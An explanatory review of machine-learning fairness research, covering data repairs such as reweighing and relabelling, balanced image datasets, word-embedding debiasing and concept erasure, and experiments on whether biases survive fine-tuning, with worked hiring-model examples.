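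A conventional algorithm gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points (8%) higher than it gave white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The corrected version eliminated the gap, and its average squared error was 12.1% lower. Arnold and colleagues call this a rare "free lunch" because fairness corrections usually reduce accuracy. However, the two gains came from different steps. Correcting for the missing outcomes improved accuracy but hardly changed the racial gap, while adjusting the inputs removed the gap but slightly reduced accuracy. When they adjusted the inputs using only released defendants, the remaining gap was small and statistically insignificant. Selective labels, a serious problem in theory, therefore made little difference to fairness in this case.

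The results still depend on extending a line beyond the data, since even lenient judges detained some people. They also depend on what counts as misconduct. Arrest is a poor proxy for crime if police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, and randomly assigning judges doesn't correct for that. The economists found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, so this objection is less serious here.

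The remaining obstacle is legal, because the corrected algorithm has to use each defendant's race to subtract the excess. Under US law, an algorithm that doesn't use race may be unlawful if it gives Black people higher scores than others who pose the same risk, but using race to prevent this may also be unlawful because it treats people differently by race.

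## Experiments that repair the data for a single task

One way to avoid this legal obstacle is to use race or gender only while preparing the training data, so that the finished model never receives it. Kamiran and Calders (2011) proposed several such repairs in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. They did not want models to use gender to make decisions, partly because the law may hold a firm accountable for such a model's decisions.

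Working through the hiring records first makes it easier to see what experiments on these repairs can detect.

### Five repairs to the hiring records

The firm hired 250 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women, and 100 of the women it rejected were suited to the job. Suppose the model's inputs include each applicant's gender or other features that reveal it.

Relabelling changes some women from "not hired" to "hired" and the same number of men from "hired" to "not hired", until the two hiring rates match. Kamiran and Calders calculate the number of swaps by multiplying the gap in hiring rates by the number of women and the number of men, then dividing by the total number of people. For the firm this gives 0.2 × 500 × 500 / 1,000, or 50 swaps. The engineer trains a model on the biased records, then picks the rejected women with the highest scores and the hired men with the lowest. The 50 women would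 all be suited, since suited women score 0.6 and unsuited women 0. But the 50 men would be suited too, because the managers hired no unsuited men, so the repaired records would still contain 100 wrong labels.

Reweighing leaves every label alone and changes how much each example counts during training:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

The numerator of this fraction is the share of the records that a combination would have if gender and hiring were unrelated, and the denominator is its actual share. Half of the applicants are women and the firm hired 40% of all applicants, so hired women should make up 20% of the records. They make up 15%, so each one counts 0.20 / 0.15 = 1.33 times. By the same calculation, a rejected woman counts 0.86 times, a hired man 0.80 times and a rejected man 1.20 times. The 150 hired women now count as 200 and the 350 rejected women as 300. The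 men's weighted totals are also 200 and 300, so both groups have a weighted hiring rate of 40%.

The 100 wrongly rejected women are still in the data as "not hired", though together they now count as 86. A suited woman's score rises from 0.60 to 0.70 (200 out of 286), while a suited man's stays at 1.00. If the firm fills 250 vacancies with the highest scorers, every job still goes to a man. Reweighing achieves more when the firm uses a cut-off. If the managers had hired only 120 suited women, reweighing would raise a suited woman's score from 0.48 to 0.63, so a cut-off of 0.5 would now admit all suited women.

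If a learning program cannot use weights, the engineer can get the same totals by resampling, which means copying some hired women and rejected men and dropping some rejected women and hired men. Picking them at random has about the same effect as reweighing. Kamiran and Calders also propose a "preferential" version that copies and drops borderline cases. On the firm's data, it would drop the records of 50 of the 100 wrongly rejected women, because they have the highest scores among the rejected.

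Counterfactual augmentation adds a copy of every example with the gender swapped and the label unchanged. The firm would then have 1,000 applications from each gender, with 400 of each hired, and every suited applicant would score 0.80. Withholding the gender column had the same result. Augmentation also has the same weakness, because a copy that keeps the career break still hints at the original applicant's gender.

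| Repair | Suited women's score | Suited men's score | Suited people marked "not hired" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 1.00 | 100 women |
| Relabelling | 0.80 | 0.80 | 50 women, 50 men |
| Reweighing | 0.70 | 1.00 | 100 women |
| Preferential resampling | 0.80 | 1.00 | 50 women |
| Gender-swapped copies | 0.80 | 0.80 | 100 women, 100 male copies |
| Second panel reassesses rejected women | 1.00 | 1.00 | Nobody |

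The fifth repair, collecting more data, would change nothing if the same managers supplied the labels. The other four equalise the hiring rates in the data, so they debias the records in the most common sense of the word. Unlike the second panel, they do not recover the correct labels. They also leave the application form and the definition of "suited" unchanged, so the political choices in the records remain.

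Augmentation is more useful for text, where deleting gendered names and pronouns would break the sentences. Leavy, Meaney and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Learning Data Sets*, cite an earlier experiment in which training on gender-swapped text reduced gender bias in a model's predictions. Their own study of newspaper language suggests that swapping can produce sentences people rarely write, because "career woman" and "working mother" have no popular male equivalents. They also found that *The Guardian* in 2018 linked women with "hysteria", possibly in articles criticising the stereotype. A model could learn the link from such criticism, so deleting sexist articles would not fully remove the bias either.

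### Accuracy against biased labels

Kamiran and Calders knew that their methods did not identify the people the managers had misjudged. That would have required assumptions about who was more likely to have a wrong label, and they thought such assumptions would favour any method based on them. They therefore measured accuracy against the recorded labels, but conceded that this was debatable if a biased process had produced the labels.

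This choice affects their best-known theoretical result, that fairness reduces accuracy. They prove that, for a model that matches the records perfectly, closing the gap in selection rates lowers accuracy by at least the gap multiplied by the smaller group's share of the data. For the firm that is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percentage points. Hiring all 500 suited applicants lowers accuracy by exactly this much, because it departs from the records in 100 cases out of 1,000, and the managers were wrong in all 100.

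Their main test used US census data on 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. A decision tree, which classifies people through a series of yes-or-no questions, predicted high incomes for men 16.48 percentage points more often than for women. Removing the sex column left a gap of 16.65 points. Preferential resampling cut it to 3.32 points, and accuracy fell only from 86.05% to 84.3%. In Dutch census data, however, removing the column roughly halved a gap of 34.91 points.

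The repaired model selected men and women at nearly equal rates among people it had not seen. But income is a recorded amount, unlike a manager's opinion of an applicant. If the census figures were right, the repaired model overestimated women's incomes or underestimated men's. That may be desirable when a bank uses predicted income to decide whom to lend to, but it makes the model's predictions less accurate.

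### Balanced photographs

Perhaps the most intuitive repair is to train a model on equal numbers of men and women with each object or in each activity. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, using two collections of photographs. COCO labels the objects in each picture, and imSitu labels an activity such as cooking. They deleted pictures until each label appeared about as often with women as with men, then trained a network to predict the labels. They trained a second network to predict from the first one's outputs whether a picture showed a man or a woman. Random guesses would be right half the time.

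Even a perfect model's predictions reveal something about gender if the objects do, as when most pictures of handbags show women. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured how well a network could guess gender from the correct labels, after adding enough random mistakes to make the labels as inaccurate as the model's predictions. They use "bias amplification" to mean how much better the network guesses gender from the model's predictions than from these altered labels.

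| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 22,826 | 6,156 | 24,301 | 14,684 |
| Gender guessed from correct labels | 67.72% | 53.15% | 68.26% | 53.99% |
| Gender guessed from the model's outputs | 70.46% | 63.22% | 76.93% | 74.83% |
| Gender guessed from labels with random mistakes | 60.53% | 52.85% | 56.46% | 53.20% |
| Amplification (percentage points) | 9.93 | 10.37 | 20.47 | 21.63 |

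Balancing removed most of the link between labels and gender, yet amplification did not fall. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models were using unlabelled features of the images. Suppose that children often appear in cooking scenes, and that across the whole collection they appear more with women than with men. A model may then treat children as a sign of cooking and predict "cooking" too often for women, even though the training pictures show equal numbers of men and women cooking. COCO labels only 80 kinds of object, and an engineer cannot balance a dataset for features that are not labelled. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly.

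The paper's title is fair, but balancing does achieve something. In COCO, the second network's success fell by about seven points, although this may partly reflect a less accurate model, since balancing discarded almost three quarters of the pictures. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models, because the second network received their detailed scores but only yes-or-no versions of the correct labels, which carry less information. Finally, every network had already been trained on ImageNet, so the balanced pictures were not its only source of associations.

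Changing the training worked better than changing the data. Wang and colleagues added a second network, trained to predict gender from the model's internal numbers, and penalised the model whenever that network succeeded. On the original COCO pictures, this cut amplification from 9.93 to 4.57 points, while the model's F1 score, which counts both missed objects and false alarms, fell only from 53.75 to 52.54. Combining this method with balanced data cut amplification to 2.51 points, but the F1 score fell to 38.98. Gender could still be detected in the outputs 54.91% of the time, so a small trace of it remained.

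### Gender in the background

In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) looked for clues that such a model might use. They hid parts of each COCO picture, then trained networks to tell pictures of men from pictures of women. They measured how often a network ranks a random picture of a woman as more female than a random picture of a man, so guessing would score 50%.

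| What the network could see | Success |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% |
| A list of the labelled objects | 75.4% |
| The background, with a black box over the person | 70.8% |
| The person's pose, with size and position standardised | 58.0% |
| The average colour of the picture (three numbers) | 58.0% |

Colour helps distinguish pictures of men from pictures of women because many pictures of men show grassy sports fields, while many pictures of women are close-ups of people with fairly light skin. On average, women filled 18% of the frame and men 13%. Several clues also worked in a second collection, OpenImages, so they are not unique to COCO.

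These results count against scrubbing, which means blurring or masking people so that a model cannot learn from their gender. When Meister and colleagues trained Wang's opponent network to hide gender by deleting parts of the picture, 76.8% of the pixels it deleted came from the background. Some of those pixels would have helped a model to recognise objects. Meister and colleagues conclude that engineers cannot remove gender from such pictures without also removing information needed for the task. They recommend deciding which differences are acceptable for a given purpose, accounting for gender explicitly in the model, and measuring errors separately for each group.

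Their word "futile" goes a little far. Masking the person reduces success from 93.4% to 70.8%, which is a large reduction for anyone who can accept some gender information. Background covers most of a typical picture, so 76.8% does not mean that the method favored background over people. The version that deletes pixels was also the least effective of the three that Wang's team had tried. Meister and colleagues acknowledge that a clue in the data need not harm anyone, since a model trained for another task may never use it. Their experiments show how hard it would be to remove every trace of gender, but they do not measure whether any model treated women worse.

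### A task with nothing hidden

Real photographs contain too many features to balance. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics* (2021), Reddy, Sharma and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task. They took handwritten digits, called the even ones "eligible", and gave each picture a red or blue background to represent two social groups. They trained about 3,000 models, including those for tests on the census income data. Some were ordinary networks, and the others each used one of seven methods that change the training to reduce bias.

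The researchers then skewed the training data in two ways and tested every model on balanced data. In one series, they made blue backgrounds rare, down to one picture in a thousand. In the other, they linked blue backgrounds to ineligibility by putting them on 90% of odd digits and only 10% of even ones. The models became less accurate and less fair as the skew increased, and linking the background to eligibility did more harm than making it rare. This is good evidence that balancing can work, because the same methods performed best on the balanced data. But the conditions were very favourable, since the group feature was known and the pictures had no unlabelled content that could also indicate the group, as children did in the kitchen pictures.

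They also tested whether collecting more data would help. They kept blue backgrounds at one in a thousand but made the dataset up to a thousand times larger, so that 25 blue pictures became 25,000. The extra blue pictures helped an ordinary network little, so for that network their proportion mattered more than their number. A model using one of the bias-reducing methods did improve, though it still performed worse than it did on balanced data.

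The methods often made error rates more equal without hiding the group. A separate classifier could still recover the background colour from the models' internal numbers, in many cases more easily than from an untreated network. A model can therefore improve by the standard of equal error rates while getting worse by the standard of leaving no trace of the group. Reddy and colleagues think the methods succeeded mainly by balancing the groups during training.

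### The dispute over word embeddings

Researchers who study text had already argued about this difference. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, which a program learns from the words that appear near that word. Words with similar meanings get similar lists. In the 2010s many language programs took these lists as input, so a biased embedding worked like biased data for any program that used it.

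Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied a word embedding trained on Google News, which represents each word as 300 numbers. They had a program generate 150 analogies based on "she" and "he", and asked ten American online workers to judge each one. For 29 of the analogies, at least half the workers saw a stereotype, such as pairing "nurse" with "she" and "surgeon" with "he".

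Their repair treats the lists of numbers as positions in space. Subtracting "he" from "she", "man" from "woman" and so on for ten pairs gives ten differences, which mostly point the same way. Call this shared gender direction *g*, with length 1. For every word *w* that ought to be neutral, the method computes

*w* − (*w* · *g*)*g*

and rescales the result to length 1. The bracket measures how far the word lies along the gender direction, and the subtraction removes that part. A further step moves pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that "babysit" is equally close to both.

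A simplified embedding with two numbers per word shows what this repair can miss. The first number represents gender, with "she" at (1, 0) and "he" at (−1, 0). "Receptionist" is at (0.6, 0.8) and "captain" is at (−0.6, −0.8). The repair sets the first number to zero for both jobs, and after rescaling they are at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each job is now as far from "she" as from "he", but anyone who knows a few other stereotyped words can still tell from the second number which job used to be closer to "she".

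Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that gender associations survived the repair in the real embedding. They used a program to sort the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original gender with 99.9% accuracy before the repair and 92.5% after it. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 repaired words and tested it on 4,000 others. It recovered the original gender of 88.88% of them, compared with 98.25% before the repair. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it still had neighbours such as "receptionist" and "caregiver". A second method, which pushes gender into a single number that users can discard, did worse, as the classifier still recovered the gender of 96.53% of the words.

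So the repair met the standard that Bolukbasi's team had set, equal distance from "she" and "he", but left traces of gender. The team had described such "indirect bias", though Gonen and Goldberg complain that the team never measured how much remained after the repair. The practical harm is less certain. Gonen and Goldberg warn that software for sorting CVs could learn from the remaining clues, but they did not train any such software. They also chose the most strongly gendered words, which included "bra" and "breastfeeding". Such words would be near each other in any useful embedding, so some of what the classifier recovered was ordinary meaning.

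### Can a trace be erased, and should it be?

Gonen and Goldberg's result applies to the methods of 2016 to 2018. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) presents a method that removes gender almost completely from GloVe, another widely used embedding. Classifiers that look for more complicated patterns than a single direction then predict gender little better than chance. The trace that survived the older repair was therefore not permanent, at least in word embeddings.

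However, a successful test on an embedding does not guarantee much about programs that use it. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) considers data from which a simple type of classifier can no longer recover gender. Under certain assumptions, a program that uses this data to choose between two answers cannot reveal gender through its choice either. But if the program chooses among many answers, its choices can potentially reveal gender completely.

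A more basic problem is that erasing gender overall may be the wrong aim. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that two kinds of erasure conflict whenever the group is associated with the thing to be predicted. For a simple version of the argument, suppose that in the hiring example half of the men and 30% of the women are suited, and that we keep only the model's score. If gender has no effect among equally suited people, suited applicants of both sexes have the same average score, *a*, and unsuited applicants have the same average score, *b*. The men's average is then 0.5*a* + 0.5*b* and the women's is 0.3*a* + 0.7*b*. Erasing gender overall requires these averages to be equal, which happens only if *a* = *b*, and then the score doesn't indicate suitability.

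An engineer who insists on a useful score with equal averages for men and women must accept that equally suited men and women will score differently. The researchers found the same pattern in four image models, using 85 pairs of attributes from a collection of celebrity photographs. After a standard method had erased one attribute overall, a classifier could still detect it among pictures with the same value of the other attribute. The same happened with chest X-rays. An audit of the whole collection suggested that nobody could learn more about whether a patient had a chest tube than the diagnosis already revealed, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

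He and colleagues propose erasing the attribute separately within each diagnosis, which preserves much more of the information that doctors need. The firm would have to erase gender separately among suited and unsuited applicants, so it would need to know who was suited. If it had only its managers' labels, it would see hiring rates of 50% and 30% and face the conflict even if men and women were equally suited.

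### Large comparisons of methods

*Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) examined projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used fairness software. It found that 37.9% of these projects repaired the data, most often by resampling, and 17.2% adjusted the model's outputs.

The largest comparison favours adjusting a model's outputs. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models on six datasets, most of them from a US census survey. They tested ordinary models, two kinds of data repair and three methods that change the training against an output adjustment that Hardt had co-invented in 2016, which sets a separate cut-off for each group.

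Cruz and Hardt thought that earlier comparisons had been unfair to this method in two ways. The newer methods often started from a better model, and they could leave a small gap between groups, while this method had to close the gap entirely by adjusting cut-offs. Cruz and Hardt first reset every model's cut-offs to the most accurate ones, a step they call "unprocessing", to find out which model had the best underlying scores. They then adjusted that model's cut-offs to allow gaps of various sizes. On every dataset, the result matched or beat all the other methods at every size of gap. The data repairs had "lacklustre" results, and one of them achieved small gaps only by losing a lot of accuracy.

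This is strong evidence about tables of facts such as age and education, which Cruz and Hardt tested, but they left images and text for later work. Both of the data repairs they tested transform the features, so they did not test relabelling or reweighing. On two of the five census tasks, the model with the best underlying scores was trained on repaired data. Using separate cut-offs for each group also requires knowing every new applicant's group, which brings back the legal problem that Kamiran and Calders wanted to avoid.

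The comparison uses "debiased" to mean equal error rates, and counts errors against each dataset's own labels. Using the labels this way is reasonable when they record facts, such as whether somebody has a job. But on the hiring records, a model that copied the managers' decisions, including their mistakes, would score best.

More recent work has not settled on a single best method. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) says that methods that change the training give the best balance of accuracy and fairness in most cases, which conflicts with Cruz and Hardt's results for tabular data. It also notes that data repair often lacks strong guarantees about how much accuracy will be lost. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) updates reweighing by searching for good weights instead of calculating them from a formula, and concludes that their effectiveness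 depends on which fairness measure the search optimises. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compares large language models with eight traditional methods and is sceptical about using the models for debiasing.

Equal rates can also hide harm to some or all of the groups. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) cites a comparison of image models in which the methods improved fairness by making performance worse for every group. It also cites a comparison covering images and text, in which the methods harmed the best-off group without helping the worst-off. The firm would do the same if it closed its gap by turning down 100 suited men. To detect this, a comparison has to report each group's results before and after the repair, as well as the difference between groups.

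## Experiments that adapt a trained model to new data

Repairs such as reweighing rely on the model learning only from the repaired records. But a pretrained model has already learned from someone else's data, and since about 2020 researchers have tested whether the effects of that earlier training survive fine-tuning.

### Why new examples can miss an old bias

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, begin with a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Call the list of weights *w* and the list of an example's features *x*. Each step of fine-tuning changes the weights by

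−(step size) × (prediction − label) × *x*

The step size and the error are single numbers, so every step moves the weights along the direction of a new example. After any number of steps on *n* examples,

*w*(new) = *w*(old) + *c*₁*x*₁ + *c*₂*x*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*x*ₙ

where the *c*'s are numbers that depend on the errors. Mathematicians call the set of all such sums the span of the examples. Now take a direction *v* at right angles to every new example, so that *v* · *x* is zero for each of them. Then *v* · *w* is the same before and after fine-tuning. If the old model depended on *v*, the new one depends on it just as much, however long the training lasts and however accurate the labels are. Such a direction always exists when there are fewer new examples than features.

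The earlier hiring model, *a* × test result + *b* × career break, illustrates this with two features. Suppose it starts with a correct *a* of 1 but a biased *b* of −0.3 instead of 0. The firm fine-tunes the model on one new applicant, who has a test result of 1, a career break and a correct label of 1. Her features are (1, 1), so each training step changes *a* and *b* by the same amount. Training stops when the prediction has risen from 0.7 to 1, at *a* = 1.15 and *b* = −0.15. The difference *a* − *b* stays at 1.3 because the direction (1, −1) is at right angles to (1, 1).

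The model now scores this applicant correctly, but it gives 1.15 to anyone with the same test result and no career break. Half of the old penalty remains, even though the new data included a correctly labeled applicant with a break. Another accurate example, of a person without a break, would correct both numbers. But a real model can have thousands of features, and a small dataset leaves many directions uncovered.

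The proof covers only linear models. In a deep network, changing one layer also changes the input to later layers, so a bias can shift even if no new example bears on it directly. Many training programs also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which gradually removes whatever the new data don't reinforce. The proof shows that bias can survive training on accurate data, but not how often this happens.

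### Yellow squares, dogs and old men

Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures and trained a network on the altered dataset. They then adapted the network to other image collections, none of which contained the square. In some tests they replaced the last layer with an untrained one and trained only that layer, while in others they trained every layer. Afterwards they added the square to test pictures that the network had classified correctly and counted how many it now got wrong.

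When layers were kept frozen, the square caused mistakes across the datasets tested. Retraining all the layers weakened the effect, and other network designs seemed to resist it better than the one used in the main experiments. The number of dog pictures that had carried the square did not clearly affect how much of the bias survived.

The team then repaired the new data by adding the square to random pictures from every class, so that it no longer predicted the class. Retraining every layer now removed the bias, but some of it remained when layers were frozen. Since the last layer was new, the remaining bias must have come from the frozen layers, which presumably still turned the square into features associated with dogs.

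The team also tested associations more likely to occur by accident than yellow squares on dogs. They trained a network on photographs in which dogs, but not cats, appeared with people. They then adapted it to 485 pictures of each animal with no people in them, so none of the new pictures contradicted the old association. The presence of a person still strongly affected the network's choice between "dog" and "cat", with or without frozen layers.

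The face experiment gives more reason to doubt that balanced data can repair a biased model. The team took photographs of 4,000 old men, 4,000 young women, 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. A network trained on these to tell old faces from young ones learned to use gender as a clue. The team then fine-tuned it on 10,000 other pictures, 2,500 from each of the four groups. It still relied on gender more than a network that had started from balanced data, even when fine-tuning could change every layer.

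Finally, the team looked for biases that nobody had planted. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify chain-like patterns as chain-link fences and yellow circles as tennis balls. CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, has no class for either object. When the researchers laid the fence pattern over CIFAR-10 test pictures, the predictions of networks adapted from ImageNet shifted heavily towards a particular class, while those of networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone hardly changed. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so even a large amount of new data doesn't necessarily remove a bias learned earlier.

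This comparison tests the causal claim well because only the starting point differs. The process that preserved a sensitivity to tennis balls could also preserve a political association.

### Overwriting a biased start

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion. They trained one network to tell men from women in CelebA, which made it highly sensitive to gender, and three control networks to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned every layer of each network on 1,024 pictures to recognise one of 11 other attributes, and measured bias as the difference between women's and men's false positive rates.

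The gendered network ended up no more biased than the most biased control on 7 of the 11 attributes, but more biased on the other four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes). The starting model mattered more when the new data strongly linked the attribute to one gender, and when the attribute was harder to see than gender.

The starting model's bias also mattered more when there were few new pictures. For earrings, the gendered and control networks became about equally biased at around 512 new pictures. For eye bags, this took around 4,096. Both networks could still be biased beyond that point, because the new pictures contained gender associations of their own, but a better starting model would not have helped.

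Engineers can also change the mix of the new data. In one experiment, the fine-tuning pictures showed equal numbers of men and women, but women made up only 20% of the people with eye bags. Wang and Russakovsky raised this share, either by collecting different pictures or by reweighting the existing ones, but kept it at 20% in the test pictures. The table shows the results for MoCo, a popular pretrained model. Accuracy in the table is the chance that the network ranks a random face with eye bags above a random face without them.

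| Women's share of faces with eye bags | Accuracy, different pictures | Excess false positives for men | Accuracy, reweighted pictures | Excess false positives for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 points | 0.89 | 45 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points | 0.89 | 34 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points | 0.86 | 17 points |

With different pictures, a shift of ten percentage points nearly halved the bias without reducing accuracy. A network that uses gender as a shortcut makes more mistakes when more of the women have eye bags, so training pushes it to look at the eyes instead. But much of the original bias may have come from the skewed new pictures rather than from MoCo. The experiment shows that fine-tuning data can counteract the two biases together, but not how much each contributed.

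Adding a small amount of new data can also make up for gaps in a model's pretraining data. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned networks on 128 pictures of household objects, 10% of them from Dollar Street, a collection that includes homes in poorer countries. On Dollar Street test pictures, a network pretrained on ImageNet had the right answer among its top five guesses 8.4% of the time. One pretrained on a more geographically diverse collection reached 13.1%. Raising Dollar Street's share to 20%, or about 13 more of the 128 pictures, lifted the ImageNet network to 21.7%. That is still poor, but the improvement was larger than the one from changing the whole pretraining dataset.

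### Do frozen layers explain the disagreement?

Wang and Russakovsky think Salman's team reached a different conclusion because it froze layers. That explanation fits the yellow-square experiment, where the bias disappeared only when every layer could change, but not the face experiment. There, some dependence on gender remained even after every layer was retrained on 10,000 balanced pictures, more than twice as many as Wang and Russakovsky needed in their eye-bags experiment.

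The starting tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Salman's network had already learned to use gender to judge age, and judging age was also its new task. Wang and Russakovsky's network had learned to recognise gender but not to connect it with eye bags. The two teams also used networks of different sizes, and neither ran the other's experiment, so the disagreement is unresolved.

Freezing layers doesn't always preserve bias either. Wang and Russakovsky cite work by Kirichenko and colleagues, who reduced a network's reliance on a misleading association by retraining only its last layer. Kirichenko's team had all of CelebA's roughly 130,000 training pictures available. A last layer can learn to ignore an unhelpful feature if it is trained on enough examples where that feature leads to the wrong answer.

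In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) studied ten models from the CLIP family, which match pictures with text and often process images for larger systems. The ten had similar accuracy but different levels of bias. The researchers connected each one to the same language model and trained the resulting systems to answer questions about pictures and write captions. This training changed only a small network between the CLIP model and the language model, both of which stayed frozen.

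Ramos and colleagues tested whether the most biased CLIP models produced the most biased systems, as they should have if frozen layers preserved bias. They found no statistically significant correlation across 28 combinations of bias measures and groups. The systems also represented pictures more similarly after training, with average similarity rising from 0.940 to 0.994. The researchers suggest that the connecting network learned to fit every CLIP model to the same language model, and that this removed most of the differences.

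But the test had little power to detect moderate effects. With ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, and the strongest was 0.61. Convergence also doesn't show that the systems were fair, since they could all have taken on the same bias from the language model or the shared training data. A model's bias is also hard to reduce to one number. The CLIP model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest gender bias on pictures of guitars.

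How the original model was trained may also matter. *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (2023) reports that models pretrained on human labels, such as those of the full ImageNet, were more likely to keep their biases than models pretrained on unlabeled pictures. Fine-tuning on larger datasets was more likely to add new associations, so more data can weaken an old bias while introducing another.

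Pretraining can also change how biased a model is without passing on a bias from the pretraining data. Salmani and Lewis, in *Transfer Learning Can Introduce Bias*, studied software that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. A network pretrained on ImageNet was slightly more accurate overall than the same network trained only on scans, but its accuracy varied more between sexes and age groups. ImageNet couldn't have taught the network anything about Alzheimer's in women, so the larger gaps are not bias transfer in the usual sense. This is a single case, but it suggests that inspecting the pretraining dataset for prejudice would not catch every problem.

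A small new dataset can also introduce more bias than the old one. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) examined how much networks rely on where things are in a picture. ImageNet pretraining passed on some of this reliance, but the fine-tuned networks had slightly less of it than networks trained from scratch.

### Biographies and toxic comments

The first large tests on text used RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned it for two tasks, predicting a person's occupation from an online biography with the pronouns removed and spotting toxic comments in Wikipedia discussions. In the first task, the model recognised surgeons less often when the biography had originally used "she". In the second, it too often flagged harmless comments that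 mentioned groups such as gay people.

Steed and colleagues tried to remove the bias before fine-tuning by subtracting a bias direction from the model's representations of words, much like the repair of word embeddings. This changed RoBERTa's associations between pronouns and jobs but had almost no effect on the finished classifier. At every strength of the correction, the classifier was still 1.3 times more likely to recognise a surgeon described as "he" than one described as "she".

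They also replaced RoBERTa's pretrained parameters with random numbers to remove everything it had learned. After training on the biographies, this model was less accurate than the pretrained one (80.4% against 86.3%), but its bias across the 28 occupations followed nearly the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.93. The biographies alone were enough to produce the bias. In the toxicity task, the correlation was weaker, at 0.64, and removing the pretraining modestly reduced the typical bias.

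A statistical analysis supported the same conclusion. In the biographies, a 10% increase in the share of women in an occupation went with a 6.5% rise in the classifier's success on women relative to men. Reducing the pretrained model's bias by the same amount as the correction had for nurses went with a change of only 0.5%. For toxic comments, a 10% increase in a group's share of toxic mentions went with 6.3% more false alarms, while a large increase in RoBERTa's negative associations with the group went with 3.7% more.

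When Steed and colleagues balanced the new data by discarding biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women, the pattern of bias barely changed. The share of women in an occupation had predicted the bias but was not its direct cause, and balancing the numbers did not change how the biographies described men and women.

In the toxicity task, the researchers deleted every mention of the groups from the fine-tuning data. This erased the old pattern of bias in a model without pretraining, where the new pattern had a correlation of 0.09 with the original. In pretrained RoBERTa, the correlation was 0.93, so the pattern remained almost intact. RoBERTa classified the word "gay" on its own as toxic, and the researchers suspect it had learned this from insults on the web. Deleting the word from the fine-tuning data also removed every example that could have corrected the association,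 as we would expect from the argument about spans.

### Can a repair survive too?

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether the effects of debiasing can persist through later fine-tuning. They used two collections of posts labelled for hate speech, one from the social network Gab and one from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. They first fine-tuned RoBERTa on one collection, with a penalty for relying on words such as "Muslim". Then they replaced the final classifier and fine-tuned on the other collection without a penalty. They tested the model on 25,000 harmless sentences from *The New York Times* that each mention a group.

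| Preparation before the final task | Harmless sentences accepted, final task Stormfront | Harmless sentences accepted, final task Gab |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 72.1% |
| Other collection, no penalty | 77.0% | 66.7% |
| Other collection, with penalty | 81.2% | 75.3% |
| None, but penalty during the final task | 83.7% | 81.2% |

The repair carried over in both directions, though applying the penalty during the final task worked better. Some of these figures varied by around ten points between training runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain. For tweets in African American English, repairing the model before the final task helped, even though repairing it during that task had failed. But a model repaired on occupation prediction and then adapted to work out whom a pronoun refers to was more biased than one with no earlier task.

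Freezing the repaired layers to protect them raised the accepted share to 84.5% on Gab but lowered it to 64.6% on Stormfront. In both cases, the models became worse at detecting hate speech. Jin and colleagues suggest that a partly frozen model is less flexible and relies on crude clues.

Jin's and Steed's seemingly conflicting results come from different kinds of correction. Steed's altered the word representations, while Jin's changed how the model performed a task similar to the final one. Steed and colleagues consider the findings compatible because both show that an extra round of fine-tuning can partly overwrite earlier biases.

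### Newer language models

Developers now often adapt large models with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which never changes the original parameters. As *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains, LoRA freezes each large table of weights, *W*₀, and adds the product of two thin tables:

*W* = *W*₀ + *s* × *BA*

Training changes only *B* and *A*, and *s* is a fixed scaling factor. A *W*₀ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* and *A* are thin tables with a typical width of eight numbers, they contain 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. Training so few numbers saves a lot of memory but limits how the model can change, and earlier research found that LoRA models "learn less but forget less". *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (2026), a mathematical analysis, finds that stronger pretraining can slow later adaptation.

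Neither paper is about social bias, but they give a reason to expect old biases to last longer under LoRA. LoRA does not freeze the model's behaviour, though, because the added tables can cancel part of what *W*₀ does.

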